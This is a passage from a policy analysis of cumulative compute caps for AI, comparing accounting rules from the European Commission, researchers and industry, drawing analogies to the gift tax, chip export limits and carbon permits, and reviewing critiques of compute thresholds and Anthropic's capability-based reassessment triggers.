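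A separate rule covers modifiers who do not know the original model's compute and cannot estimate it. Their limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it doesn't. For a model trained with 5×10^26 FLOP, the ordinary limit would be about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, but a modifier who cannot know or estimate the figure may use only 3.3×10^24 FLOP, about a fiftieth as much. Modifiers therefore have a strong reason to find out the original model's compute, which they would not have under a rule that counted only the compute they knew about.

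A cap could not use the one-third test unchanged. A modifier below the one-third threshold is not the model's provider, so if only providers had accounts under the cap, the modifier's compute would not reduce anyone's allowance.

### Rival accounting standards

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting all the compute that a developer uses on the way to the final system, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned branches of development. They would treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so two partners could not each report half of a model's compute. They are most concerned about distillation, and point out that the widely quoted $6 million budget for DeepSeek-V3 leaves out the training of R1, which was used to help train V3.

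Casper and his co-authors exempt resources that anyone can get for free, such as a model with openly published weights, because records of their origins are often inconsistent and everyone can start from them without effort. But the exemption creates an open-release loophole. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, a developer could train a base model with 9×10^25, publish the weights, treat its own model as a free resource, and use another 9×10^25 to train it further. They suggest that regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released recently, for example in the six months before work on the new model began.

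A developer could wait seven months. It would lose that time and give its base model to every competitor, but this may not deter a company much if it publishes its weights anyway. Two companies could also take turns building on each other's latest release, as long as they had no formal agreement. Casper and colleagues mention one possible response from California's vetoed SB 1047, which had a second threshold for further work on a model the bill already covered.

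The Commission's guidelines have a similar loophole for data. Providers must count the compute used to produce any weights they start from, whether or not those weights are public. However, they do not have to count the compute used to generate public synthetic data, and the guidelines make no exception for data the provider published itself. A provider could apparently exclude this compute from its total by posting its synthetic data online.

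The two standards also differ on safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can show in an auditable report that they don't also make the model more capable. The Commission exempts tests but not refusal training, which updates the model's parameters. This hardly matters with a threshold, but under a cap every FLOP of refusal training leaves one less for improving the model, so a developer close to the limit would be tempted to skimp on it.

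Casper's group also wants separate thresholds for compute and money, because developers can substitute one for the other. A developer can generate data with a model, which takes a lot of compute but little money, or pay people to write examples by hand, which is expensive but takes no compute. Bills are also useful evidence when a developer queries another company's model and cannot see the hardware it runs on.

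*Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre, recommends counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the deployed model, unless it falls under a specific exclusion with clear criteria. Lennart Heim, one of the study's four authors, had argued with Leonie Koessler in 2024 for counting pre-training alone. The study explains that this has become harder to defend because gains in capability, which used to come mainly from pre-training, now also come from synthetic data, longer reasoning when a model answers, and self-play, in which a model practices against itself. It adds that its recommendations would likely have been different a year earlier.

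Because algorithms keep improving, they also advise regulators to use compute thresholds only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, not to track a fixed level of capability.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a brief on counting compute in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the Forum would exclude open resources and the training of teacher models, and its count seems to cover little beyond the final model's own training from start to finish. The position of Casper's group was closer to the Commission's draft guidelines, which counted the training of teacher models, although the final version dropped it.

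### One project under each rule

An invented example shows how much these rules differ. A company trains a teacher model with 6.5×10^25 FLOP. It then uses 1.2×10^25 FLOP to generate training examples with the teacher, and keeps half of them. Engineers use 9×10^24 FLOP to test several versions of a student model, learn from the results, and discard the versions. The company then pre-trains the final student from random weights with 3×10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 2×10^24 FLOP. The project uses 1.18×10^26 FLOP in total.

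The table shows the student's total in units of 10^25 FLOP. In the first case, the company does everything itself and publishes nothing. In the second, another firm owns the teacher, and the company pays for its answers. In the third, the company publishes the teacher and the examples, then waits seven months before starting on the student.

| Rule | All in-house | Teacher belongs to another firm | Teacher and examples published first |
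|---|---|---|---|
| Every ancestor, discarded trials included | 11.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| Casper and colleagues | 11.8 | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| European Commission | 4.4 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| California's SB 53 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Frontier Model Forum | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Erben and colleagues, parameter updates only | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Heim and Koessler | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Some of these figures depend on a judgment. The Commission's total omits the discarded trials because people, not a program, drew the lessons from them. The figure for the JRC study covers only the part that its default rule clearly includes. In the second case, Casper's group would count the answers the company buys toward its total, but apparently not the other firm's training, because the group counts what a developer uses through its own activities, purchases and partnerships.

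Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the in-house project exceeds the limit by the whole-project rule but uses less than half of it by the Commission's rule. For this project, a cap of 10^26 FLOP on the whole-project count is about as strict as a cap of 2.5×10^25 FLOP on pre-training alone. A legislature that sets the number but leaves the counting rule to a later guideline may therefore be putting off the more important decision.

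The whole-project rule is the strictest of the bounded totals, but its count is the easiest to reduce by reorganizing. The company can more than halve its count by renting a teacher model instead of training one, even though the resulting student model is the same. An industry under such a cap might well split into firms that train teachers and firms that train students, each below the limit. A regulator could respond by counting part of the teacher's training toward the buyer's total, perhaps in proportion to the buyer's share of all the teacher's answers that the seller has sold. But the buyer's count would then depend on the seller's records, which a bounded total was supposed to avoid.

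### Synthetic data and relabeling

Industry objects to counting synthetic data on the grounds that companies cannot track it reliably. A company may build up machine-written text over several years, with several models, and use it in a dozen products. Some of the text may come from suppliers who won't disclose how they made it. It is also unclear what counts as generating data, since a model may write a page from scratch, rewrite an existing page, or merely filter existing pages.

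The objection seems weak for text that a company generates itself. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each parameter in use, about a third of what it takes to train the same model on that token. If a model with 10^11 parameters in use generates 10^13 tokens, it uses about 2×10^24 FLOP. The company needs to know only which model generated the text and how much it generated, including discarded samples. For purchased text, Casper and colleagues would accept a reasonable estimate based on context and the market price of compute, with the reasoning set out in an itemized report. Shared data sets also cause little trouble when every model has its own account, because the company can enter the same compute in each.

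Leaving synthetic data out of the count would also give companies a reason to relabel training as data generation. Suppose the company in the example could make an equally good student by spending 4×10^25 FLOP on examples, keeping only the best, and halving the pre-training to 1.5×10^25. The compute for the examples and the final student would rise from 4.4×10^25 to 5.7×10^25, but a count without synthetic data would fall from 3.2×10^25 to 1.7×10^25.

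Reinforcement learning makes relabeling easier still, because the model writes the answers it learns from. If a company saved these answers in a file and trained on them the next day, it could describe all the computation before that training as data generation. Erben and colleagues note that self-play relies heavily on this kind of computation, so the relabeled share of the total could be large.

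The Commission's rule for private samples largely prevents this in assessments of whether a model poses systemic risk. For models without systemic risk, the Commission counts only the operations that directly update the parameters as training compute, and this definition also applies to the one-third test. A company that modifies such a model could therefore use any amount of compute to write examples without getting closer to one-third. It would have to count that compute only when checking the modified model against the 10^25 threshold, and even then it could leave it out if it had posted the examples online.

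## Charging an actor's past use against its next request

If a compute cap applies to each model separately, the count restarts at zero whenever a developer trains a new model from random weights. A company that has reached a cap of 10^26 FLOP on one model may immediately begin a second with the same engineers, chips and data. If the cap instead applies to the company's total use, the company can train the second model only with the compute left over from the first.

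A company account suits a cap meant to slow an actor down, but it can also restrict harmless work. A company that trains a hundred small medical models with 10^24 FLOP each uses up a cap of 10^26 FLOP, just as it would by training a single frontier model.

The actor could also be a country or the owner of the chips. A country's account adds up the compute used by every company on its territory, so a developer can't get a new allowance by founding another company there. An account for each chip owner is a weaker check on developers, because a developer could split its work evenly among five cloud companies, and each account would count only a fifth of its compute.

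An actor's total depends heavily on which work counts. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, assume that 40 percent of AI compute in 2025 and 2026 goes into training models that developers release, and 60 percent into everything else, including experiments and inference. If a typical company divides its compute the same way, counting only released models would miss more than half of it. But if everything counted, answers to users would make up too much of the total. Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, estimate that OpenAI uses around 10^27 FLOP a year to answer users, ten times a cap of 10^26. A sensible account would probably include experiments and discarded models but leave out answers to users.

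### The lifetime gift tax credit

US tax law limits the credit a donor can claim against gift tax over a lifetime. Under section 2505 of the Internal Revenue Code, *Unified Credit Against Gift Tax*, each year's credit equals the full lifetime amount then in force minus the credits allowable in all earlier periods, and giving to a new recipient does not reset it.

The credit is easier to follow in terms of the gifts it shelters. The IRS, the US tax agency, puts the exemption at $15 million for people who die in 2026, up from $13.99 million in 2025, and Morgan Lewis' *IRS Announces Increased Gift and Estate Tax Exemption Amounts for 2026* (2025) confirms that the same figures apply to lifetime gifts. Suppose a donor had used $9 million of the exemption by the end of 2025 and makes a taxable gift of $7 million in 2026:

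$15 million − $9 million = $6 million

The donor owes tax on the last $1 million. *Federal Estate Tax Exemption for 2027*, from ustax.tools, gives the rate as 40 percent, so the bill is $400,000. If the count restarted every year, the donor would owe nothing.

When the gift tax exemption rises, people who have used all of it gain only the increase. Morgan Lewis calculates that a couple who had reached their limit in 2025 could give another $2.02 million tax-free in 2026, not the full $30 million. The exemption will follow inflation from 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Annual inflation adjustments announced for tax year 2026*. Similarly, if a compute cap rose on a schedule, a company that had used up its allowance would gain only the increase.

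The gift tax section of the U.S. Code also restates old use in current terms, valuing earlier credits at this year's tax rates rather than those of the year of the gift. A compute regulator could similarly adjust past use for algorithmic progress. If better algorithms have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, work that took 10^26 FLOP three years ago would take about 6×10^24 today. Charging only the smaller figure would give early heavy users back most of the allowance they had used. Whether they deserve that depends on how much the old compute still contributes to their current models.

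A donor can give each recipient $19,000 a year without using any of the lifetime gift tax exemption, so someone with five grandchildren could pass on $950,000 over ten years at the current amount. An exemption for small training runs would open the same gap, which would be much easier to exploit because a developer can choose how many runs to split its training into.

A donor who uses up the gift tax credit can keep giving but must pay tax on further gifts, so the tax puts a price on those gifts rather than capping them.

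### The AI Diffusion Rule limited chips, not operations

The closest case in AI policy is the AI Diffusion Rule, a US export rule that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. It introduced a worldwide license requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions, and set limits measured in total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an Nvidia H100, this is 989 × 16, or about 15,800.

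Close allies were largely exempt from the limits, while China, Russia and about twenty other countries faced much stricter controls. Every other country had an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that the bureau would presume approval of each license until exports had used up the allocation, and presume denial after that. If exporters sent 30,000 H100s to a country in 2025, the allocation would cover only about 20,000 more through 2027. According to LexBlog, some countries could have their allocations increased by up to 100 percent.

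Smaller buyers did not need a license. The bureau's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)* allowed each recipient 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, in combined shipments from all exporters. An exporter cannot know what its competitors have shipped, so the buyer had to certify in advance that it had not reached the limit, and notify the bureau once it had. This puts the duty on the buyer because only the buyer knows the total. The banking rules put no such duty on a customer who uses several unconnected banks.

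The recipient's count restarted every January, although chips from earlier years still worked. A buyer that took the maximum in all three years would own about 5,100 H100s. The country allocations also did not cap the total number of chips in a country. The bureau's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* gives the example of a company whose licensed chips count against its host country's allocation. If the company obtained "validated end user" status for that country, it would get its own allocation there, and its chips would no longer count against the country's.

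The Diffusion Rule counted each chip against the allocation once, whether the chip then sat idle or ran constantly. At 40 percent of peak speed, 50,000 H100s perform about 6×10^26 FLOP in a year, and they could do the same the next year without using any more of the allocation. A cumulative cap of 10^26 FLOP would stop the same cluster after about two months.

The limits never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Later that year, a presidential order called for a federal strategy to promote American AI exports, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still includes the rule's instructions to applicants for calculating TPP for countries with an allocation.

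A new limit followed in January 2026, when the bureau began considering licenses to sell China chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires an exporter to certify that total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will be no more than half of shipments to customers in the United States. If American customers had received 400,000 of a chip and China 150,000, another 50,000 could go to China. If American sales then rose to 500,000, the remaining allowance would grow to 100,000. Past shipments to China reduce how many chips can be sent later, but the limit rises with American demand and does not restrict how much computing the chips may do.

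### Permits for inference and permits for training

Two proposals from 2026 borrow from carbon markets, in which a regulator issues permits to pollute and companies trade them. Bornstein and Bedi would apply the idea to inference and leave training alone, because they think a cap on all compute for AI development would be harsh and unrealistic. Their aims are to save energy and help small companies compete. Each large user would receive free permits every year, denominated in units of electrical power:

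*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

Here *A* is the company's allowance, *O* its output in FLOP, *B* a benchmark for the power needed per FLOP, and *C* an adjustment that is normally 1 but could be lower for a company that had broken the rules. A company that needs *E* units of power per FLOP can perform *A*/*E* FLOP. If its output was 10^27 FLOP and it exactly meets the benchmark, it can perform 10^27 again. If it needs 25 percent more power than the benchmark, its permits cover only 8×10^26, and it must buy permits for the rest. If it needs half the benchmark power, it can double its output or sell half its permits.

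Under this formula, past use increases a company's next allowance, whereas a cumulative cap would reduce it. The formula also doesn't fix the industry's total, since every company's permits grow with its output. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient, which they think will reduce total FLOP. But if *B* and *E* fall at the same rate, the company's permits cover as many FLOP as before.

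Their proof that the scheme reduces computation uses a simple model of one company. Extra FLOP improve performance with diminishing returns and cost *a* each. Under the scheme, each FLOP also uses up a permit worth *b*, which the company must buy or could have sold. The company's best choice without and with the scheme is:

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1)) without permits

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1)) with permits

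The constant *k* describes how performance improves with compute. For *k* = 1, *a* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1, use falls from 10 units to about 3. The size of the company's allowance appears in neither formula, because the model takes the permit price as given. The result shows that companies use less compute when it costs more, but not that the permits would hold the industry to a chosen total. The model covers only one year, so it omits companies' option to save unused permits for later years.

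Joel Christoph's World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, proposes limiting training instead. His proposal is closer to a budget for the pace of AI development. A regulator would decide which training runs are high-stakes and cap their total compute in each period. Developers would need tradable permits for these runs. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits per FLOP. Random audits and rising penalties would enforce the scheme.

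Christoph gives no figures, but suppose the regulator issues permits for 10^27 FLOP, and a developer with good safeguards needs only 0.8 of a permit per FLOP. If every developer reaches that standard, together they can use 1.25×10^27 FLOP. The risk weights would therefore make the actual total depend on how generous the evaluators were. Christoph also admits that developers might divide their work to keep each run below the high-stakes threshold. A company account that added up runs of every size would catch this, but it would require far more reporting than he proposes.

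### What saving, borrowing and trading change

Unused lifetime exemption from the gift tax carries over to the next year automatically, but companies can save annual permits only if a rule allows it. Suppose ten companies each receive permits for 10^26 FLOP a year for five years. The table shows how much they could use under different rules, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

| Rule | Most one company can use in year 1 | Most one company can use in year 5 | Most one company can use in five years | Most all ten can use in five years |
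|---|---|---|---|---|
| No saving, borrowing or trading | 1 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Saving only | 1 | 5 | 5 | 50 |
| Borrowing from later years only | 5 | 1 | 5 | 50 |
| Trading within each year only | 10 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| All three | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The industry's five-year total is the same in every row, but the most that one company can use in one year rises from 1 to 50. This matters a great deal for AI, because a single model trained with 5×10^27 FLOP would probably be far more capable than any of fifty models trained with 10^26 each. The same concentration would hardly matter for carbon, since warming depends mainly on total emissions. A regulator who wanted both a market and a limit on the most capable models would need a separate cap on each model or lineage.

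Saving also lets companies wait for better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, a permit saved for three years could train a model that would take sixteen permits today. The regulator could shrink saved permits at about the rate algorithms improve, though companies would then have a reason to use them at once. If borrowing is allowed, a company that uses five years of permits in its first year has promised to train nothing for the next four, but it might go bankrupt in the meantime or persuade a new government to forgive the debt.

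### Who pays for a joint run

Suppose companies X and Y jointly train a model using 10^26 FLOP. X supplies 60 percent of the compute and Y 40 percent, and each receives a copy of the weights. The charges below are in units of 10^25 FLOP.

| Rule | Charge to X | Charge to Y | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge to each | 10 | 10 | X trains alone and sells Y access |
| Pro rata | 6 | 4 | Bring in more partners with unused allowances |
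| Charge to whoever controls the weights (here X) | 10 | 0 | Give control to a new company with an empty account |

When a joint training run is charged pro rata, the charges add up to the compute actually used, so this method is the natural choice for a national total. But it makes company caps easy to pool. Ten companies with 10^26 FLOP each could train one model with 10^27, and each would own the whole model. Charging each company for the full run prevents this but discourages cooperation on harmless projects. Full charging fits a cap on company capability better, because each company can do as much with its copy as if it had trained the model alone.

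Control of the weights can be an unclear test, because one company may hold the weights while its partner has a contractual right to use them and decides what to train next. If the partners publish the weights, nobody controls them. A regulator could instead charge the past use to everyone who is allowed to copy the weights or train them further, at least until the weights are published.

One company often owns chips that another operates, so the Diffusion Rule dealt with the related question of whose limit those chips count against. Under the small-buyer exception, an owner with headquarters in the United States or a close ally could count the chips against the operator's yearly limit instead of its own. This is reasonable if the operator decides what the chips do, but it also lets an owner buy far more than its own yearly limit by finding more operators.

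### Subsidiaries, mergers and purchased models

If every legal entity had its own account, a company could found a new subsidiary whenever it used up its allowance. The exception for small buyers prevented this by defining the recipient as the ultimate parent company, so all of a parent's subsidiaries shared one limit of 26.9 million TPP. The bureau cited credible reports that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. The 2026 rule likewise presumes denial of exports to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China. A parent test works less well for joint ventures with two equal owners, where a regulator has to choose between the sharing rules in the table above.

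When two companies merge, regulators must decide whether the merged company keeps both caps or gets only one. Suppose companies A and B each have a cap of 10×10^25 FLOP, and A has used 9×10^25 while B has used 2×10^25. If the merged company keeps both caps, it has 9×10^25 left, the same total as the two had separately. But A could previously use only 1×10^25, and can now put all 9×10^25 into one model. Companies with large unused allowances would become attractive to buy for that reason alone. If the merged company gets only one cap, it has already exceeded it and can train nothing. A would then probably hire B's engineers and license its models without a formal merger.

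The estate tax offers a compromise by letting a surviving spouse take over any exemption the deceased didn't use, but only if the executor files a return and elects to transfer it. According to ustax.tools, the transferred amount stays fixed while the survivor's own exemption rises with inflation. A compute regulator could also require an application for each transfer, and refuse those in which a company is buying little except an unused allowance.

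A company that has reached its cap could spin off a new company, with no past use counted against it, and move its best engineers and models there. The simplest remedy is to charge the new company for all the compute used to train each model it takes. The old company's charge has to remain too, or the two could pass models back and forth to restore their allowances.

When a company buys a model, the training can be charged to the seller, the buyer, or both. If only the seller is charged, a company at its cap can keep improving its products by buying models. If the charge moves to the buyer, the seller can train a model, sell it, and use the recovered allowance to train another, while keeping the experience it gained. Charging both prevents this, and makes the company account resemble a lineage account for anything the company acquires. Downloading an openly published model would still have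 to be exempt, or every company that did so would lose part of its allowance.

### Whether to charge use from before the rule

A new rule must also set how much of each company's earlier use counts toward its cap. Climate negotiators have argued about a similar question for decades. In 1997, Brazil proposed that industrial countries reduce emissions according to how much their past emissions had contributed to warming. The Kyoto Protocol, adopted the same year, instead measured most countries' targets against their 1990 emissions, so countries that had emitted more that year generally got larger allowances. Supporters of historical accounting argue that rich countries used up most of the atmosphere's limited capacity for emissions and still benefit from the resulting wealth. Opponents reply that earlier generations did not know about the harm, and that their descendants should not be held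 responsible for it.

Suppose company A has used 6×10^26 FLOP and company B 2×10^26 when a regulator decides to allow another 6×10^26 between them. The regulator could give each company a fixed fraction of its past use, which Bornstein and Bedi describe as grandfathering. It could also divide the new allowance equally, or aim for equal totals over the companies' whole histories.

| Rule | New allowance for A | New allowance for B | Final total for A | Final total for B |
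|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfathering, three-quarters of past use | 4.5 | 1.5 | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| Equal shares, past use ignored | 3 | 3 | 9 | 5 |
| Equal shares of the whole history | 1 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

Ignoring past use leaves A ahead by everything it did before the rule, even though it looks neutral. The case for charging A is in some ways stronger than the case for counting historical emissions, because the company that did the training still exists and still owns the models. But A broke no rule, and B may have learned a good deal from A's published research. Charging A might also punish the company that invested most in safety.

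An AI company's past use may matter less than the carbon comparison suggests. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that total AI compute grows about 4.1-fold a year. If a company's use has grown at that rate, its use in all earlier years adds up to about a third of the current year's use (1/4.1 + 1/4.1² + … ≈ 0.32), so charging it for its whole history would take away only about four months of compute at its current rate. By comparison, humanity's carbon dioxide emissions from 1850 to 2019 total about 2,400 billion tonnes, or some sixty years of emissions at the current rate. Past use would matter more under a strict cap. If a company's new allowance were only a tenth of its current annual use, its past use would be about three times the allowance.

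The opening balance also affects what companies do while legislators are still debating. If the rule will ignore past use, companies gain by training as much as possible before it starts. Grandfathering strengthens this incentive, because each extra FLOP also increases the later allowance. Congress dealt with a similar problem when it replaced an older gift tax exemption with the present credit. The credit applied to gifts from January 1977, but donors who had used the old exemption after September 8, 1976 lost part of the new credit. A compute rule could likewise start counting on the day a government first publishes its proposal, since companies would then have warning and could keep records of what they use.

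## Limiting capability, computing speed or companies instead of totals

Accounts kept by lineage, model or company all add up FLOP, so they are useful only if FLOP are a reasonable guide to danger. Some critics think FLOP are too poor a guide for better accounting to fix the problem. They were mostly criticizing thresholds, but their objections apply more strongly to a cap.

### The case against counting compute

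Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent as many parameters. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best daily scores among models of up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent within two years. These comparisons count parameters rather than compute, and a small model uses as much compute as one ten times its size if it is trained on ten times as much data. But Hooker attributes much of the progress to cleaner data and better training methods, which a FLOP total does not measure.

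Other gains come after training. A developer can let a model search documents, or give it a book of specialized biology to read before it answers, without adding any training FLOPs. A FLOP count misses these gains, but it can also overstate risk, because two models trained with the same compute have the same count even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests.

Hooker also doubts that anyone can say where a limit should be. Policymakers need to know when a model will acquire a dangerous skill, and scaling laws don't predict this. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. The revoked US executive order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. One protein model exceeded it sixfold without appearing much more dangerous than its predecessors.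 A developer could also avoid the lower threshold by keeping biological data under half of the training data.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that compute rules suited the period when larger training runs drove most progress, because regulators could track scarce chips and energy. But OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, also improved when given more time to reason about a question. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, thought the smaller version, o1-mini, would probably have escaped California's SB 1047, a bill written for the next generation of frontier models.

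Ball's main objection is that compute thresholds give developers another reason to reduce their use of compute, which they already want to do because it is a cost. In *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he contrasts this with US rules that regulate banks by size. Banks generally want to grow, even if growth brings stricter rules. The regulator of compute also has two bad options. If it raises the threshold as the frontier advances, smaller developers soon reach the old frontier's capabilities without oversight. If it leaves the threshold alone, falling prices bring much of the industry under rules meant for a few companies.

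A cumulative cap would strengthen the incentive to save compute. A company below the cap pays only for the chips and electricity behind each FLOP. Once it has used up its allowance, it can't buy more compute at any price, so it has a strong reason to move its researchers to methods that get more capability from each FLOP. Those methods tend to spread, letting everyone build more capable models under the same cap. The regulator could then lower the cap, but it would be reacting to progress that the cap had helped to cause.

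Ball also worries that if cloud companies must identify only customers who buy enough compute to train a regulated model, someone evading the rule would know how small to make each piece of a training run. In Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, he adds that he doesn't expect the leading companies to do this, and that nobody knows how finely developers will be able to divide frontier training.

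### A filter can be cruder than a cap

Defenders answer that a threshold is only a first filter. Transformer describes a two-stage system in which regulators use compute to decide which models to test and impose restrictions only if the tests find something dangerous. Regulators could set the threshold just above the current generation of models, test the next generation, and raise the threshold if it proved harmless. Without a filter, every startup would have to pay for expensive tests, even on models that are obviously not dangerous.

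Transformer argues that a company is unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and also lie to the government about it. To cover models like o1, regulators could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference, or they could also test models that cost a certain amount or match the capabilities of those above the threshold. Ball himself accepts compute thresholds as a rough description of what the four largest companies will train over the next couple of years. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how long such a threshold stays useful and what duties it can support.

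Supporters of a cap could add a second stage too, letting a developer that has reached the cap continue if its model passes the tests. But permission to continue would then depend on capability, which raises the question of why the regulator should not limit capability directly.

Hooker's alternative is a moving threshold. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several risk measures and examine the top 5 to 10 percent, which would give them a predictable workload. The European Union defines its poverty line in a similar way, as 60 percent of the median income. The Center for Data Innovation also wants a dynamic definition of frontier models, based on capabilities relevant to the risks. It points out that the EU's AI Act already defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. A cap defined by such comparisons would always apply to some models,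 but it would rise as the industry advanced and so would never stop the industry as a whole.

### Adding up small gains in capability

A cumulative cap on capability limits the total improvement since a fixed baseline. It addresses a familiar form of splitting, in which a developer releases many updates that are each too small to require a review. If *s*₁ is the baseline model's score on a test and *sₙ* the latest version's, the total gain is:

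(*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂) + … + (*sₙ* − *sₙ*₋₁) = *sₙ* − *s*₁

The scores in between cancel, so a regulator who wants the total has to test only the baseline and the latest version. The regulator doesn't need to know how many updates came between them or how much compute they used.

In the invented series below, a gain of ten points on a benchmark requires a full safety review.

| Version | Score | Gain on the previous version | Gain on version 1 | Gain on the last reviewed version |
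|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (reviewed) | 40 | – | – | – |
| 2 | 44 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 47 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 52 | 5 | 12 | 12: review |
| 5 | 56 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 6 | 60 | 4 | 20 | 8 |
| 7 | 63 | 3 | 23 | 11: review |

The score rises from 40 to 63, but no version gains more than five points on the previous one, so a rule that compares consecutive versions never requires a review. Comparing each version with the last reviewed one leads to reviews of versions 4 and 7.

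Moving the baseline after each review makes sense for a trigger, because the reviewers have already examined the improvement, but a cap has to keep the original baseline. If the cap is 20 points above version 1, the developer can release version 6 but needs special permission for version 7.

For a single model line, that cap is equivalent to a ceiling of 60 on the score. The two differ when developers start from different baseline scores. A rival whose baseline model scored 55 could reach 75 with the same 20-point allowance, so a limit on gains would preserve its lead. A common ceiling would hold both developers to the same maximum score, and seems the better choice if the aim is to prevent a particular dangerous capability.

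### Anthropic's reassessment triggers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has used a cumulative trigger in its voluntary safety policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company compared its models with the last one to undergo a comprehensive assessment. A new assessment was due if a model was "notably more capable", which meant a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. The official in charge of the policy could also order an assessment at any time.

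Effective compute counts both FLOP and better algorithms. A model has four times the effective compute of a baseline if it does as well on the relevant tasks as the baseline would have with four times the training FLOP. Gains multiply, so three updates that each increase effective compute by a factor of 1.6 reach about 4.1 together, and the third would require an assessment even though no single update comes near 4. The six-month rule covered improvements that effective compute leaves out, such as better prompting and software that lets a model use tools. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no good way to measure them.

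Under the policy, if Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a dangerous capability, it had to treat the model as having reached that capability and strengthen its safeguards. If it could not show that the safeguards were adequate, it had to restrict deployment and further scaling. For a model just below the dangerous capability, the responsible official could set a limit lower than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were ready.

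The October 2024 revision had already lengthened the interval from three months to six. Anthropic said it had finished one round of tests three days late and wanted to avoid rushed work. A critic quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, objected that the company promised only to check "routinely" whether a trigger had been met. The critic would have preferred a firm duty to run a full assessment at least every six months.

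Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) does not include the fourfold trigger in its rules on timing. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its publicly deployed models. Between reports, it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analyzed in public. Small gains still add up under this wording, because a release without a published analysis does not change the baseline. But Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and outsiders can no longer check that decision against a number.

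The company has made at least one promise with a fixed baseline. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Each later model is compared with Opus 4.5, no matter how many versions come between.

### When a modified model becomes a new one

The European Commission faces the same problem when it decides whether a modified model counts as a new one. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out two approaches. Regulators can measure the change in behavior directly, by comparing the models' capability profiles or their answers to individual questions, or they can rely on proxies, such as the compute and data used for fine-tuning. The Commission says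 that the collection that includes this study informed its guidelines, which use a compute proxy, the one-third test.

Comparing individual answers can reveal changes that don't show up in a total score. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, but only 40 of those questions are the same. The new model has learned to answer 20 questions and lost the ability to answer 20 others. If the 20 new ones concern how to grow a pathogen, a regulator would want to know. A change in behavior isn't necessarily dangerous, though. A developer who teaches a model to answer in French has changed nearly every answer without making it more capable. Like the one-third test, either approach needs a fixed version to compare with.

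### Why capability is hard to add up

Benchmark scores have a maximum, which limits how much later versions can gain. In the invented series, once a reviewed version scores above 90, no later version can gain enough to activate the ten-point trigger. But an improvement from 90 to 99 eliminates nine-tenths of the errors, which may matter more than going from 40 to 50. The regulator could switch to a harder test, but it would have to run the baseline model on that test too, so someone must keep the baseline model working for as long as the count continues.

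Scores on different tests also have no common unit. If a model gains 12 points in programming and loses 12 in chemistry, its average stays the same, even though it may have become much better at breaking into computers. Separate accounts for each dangerous field would keep a loss in one from hiding a gain in another. Anthropic's effective compute was an attempt at a common unit. The company planned to measure it on a weighted mix of data from fields such as coding and science, but called the method an open research question.

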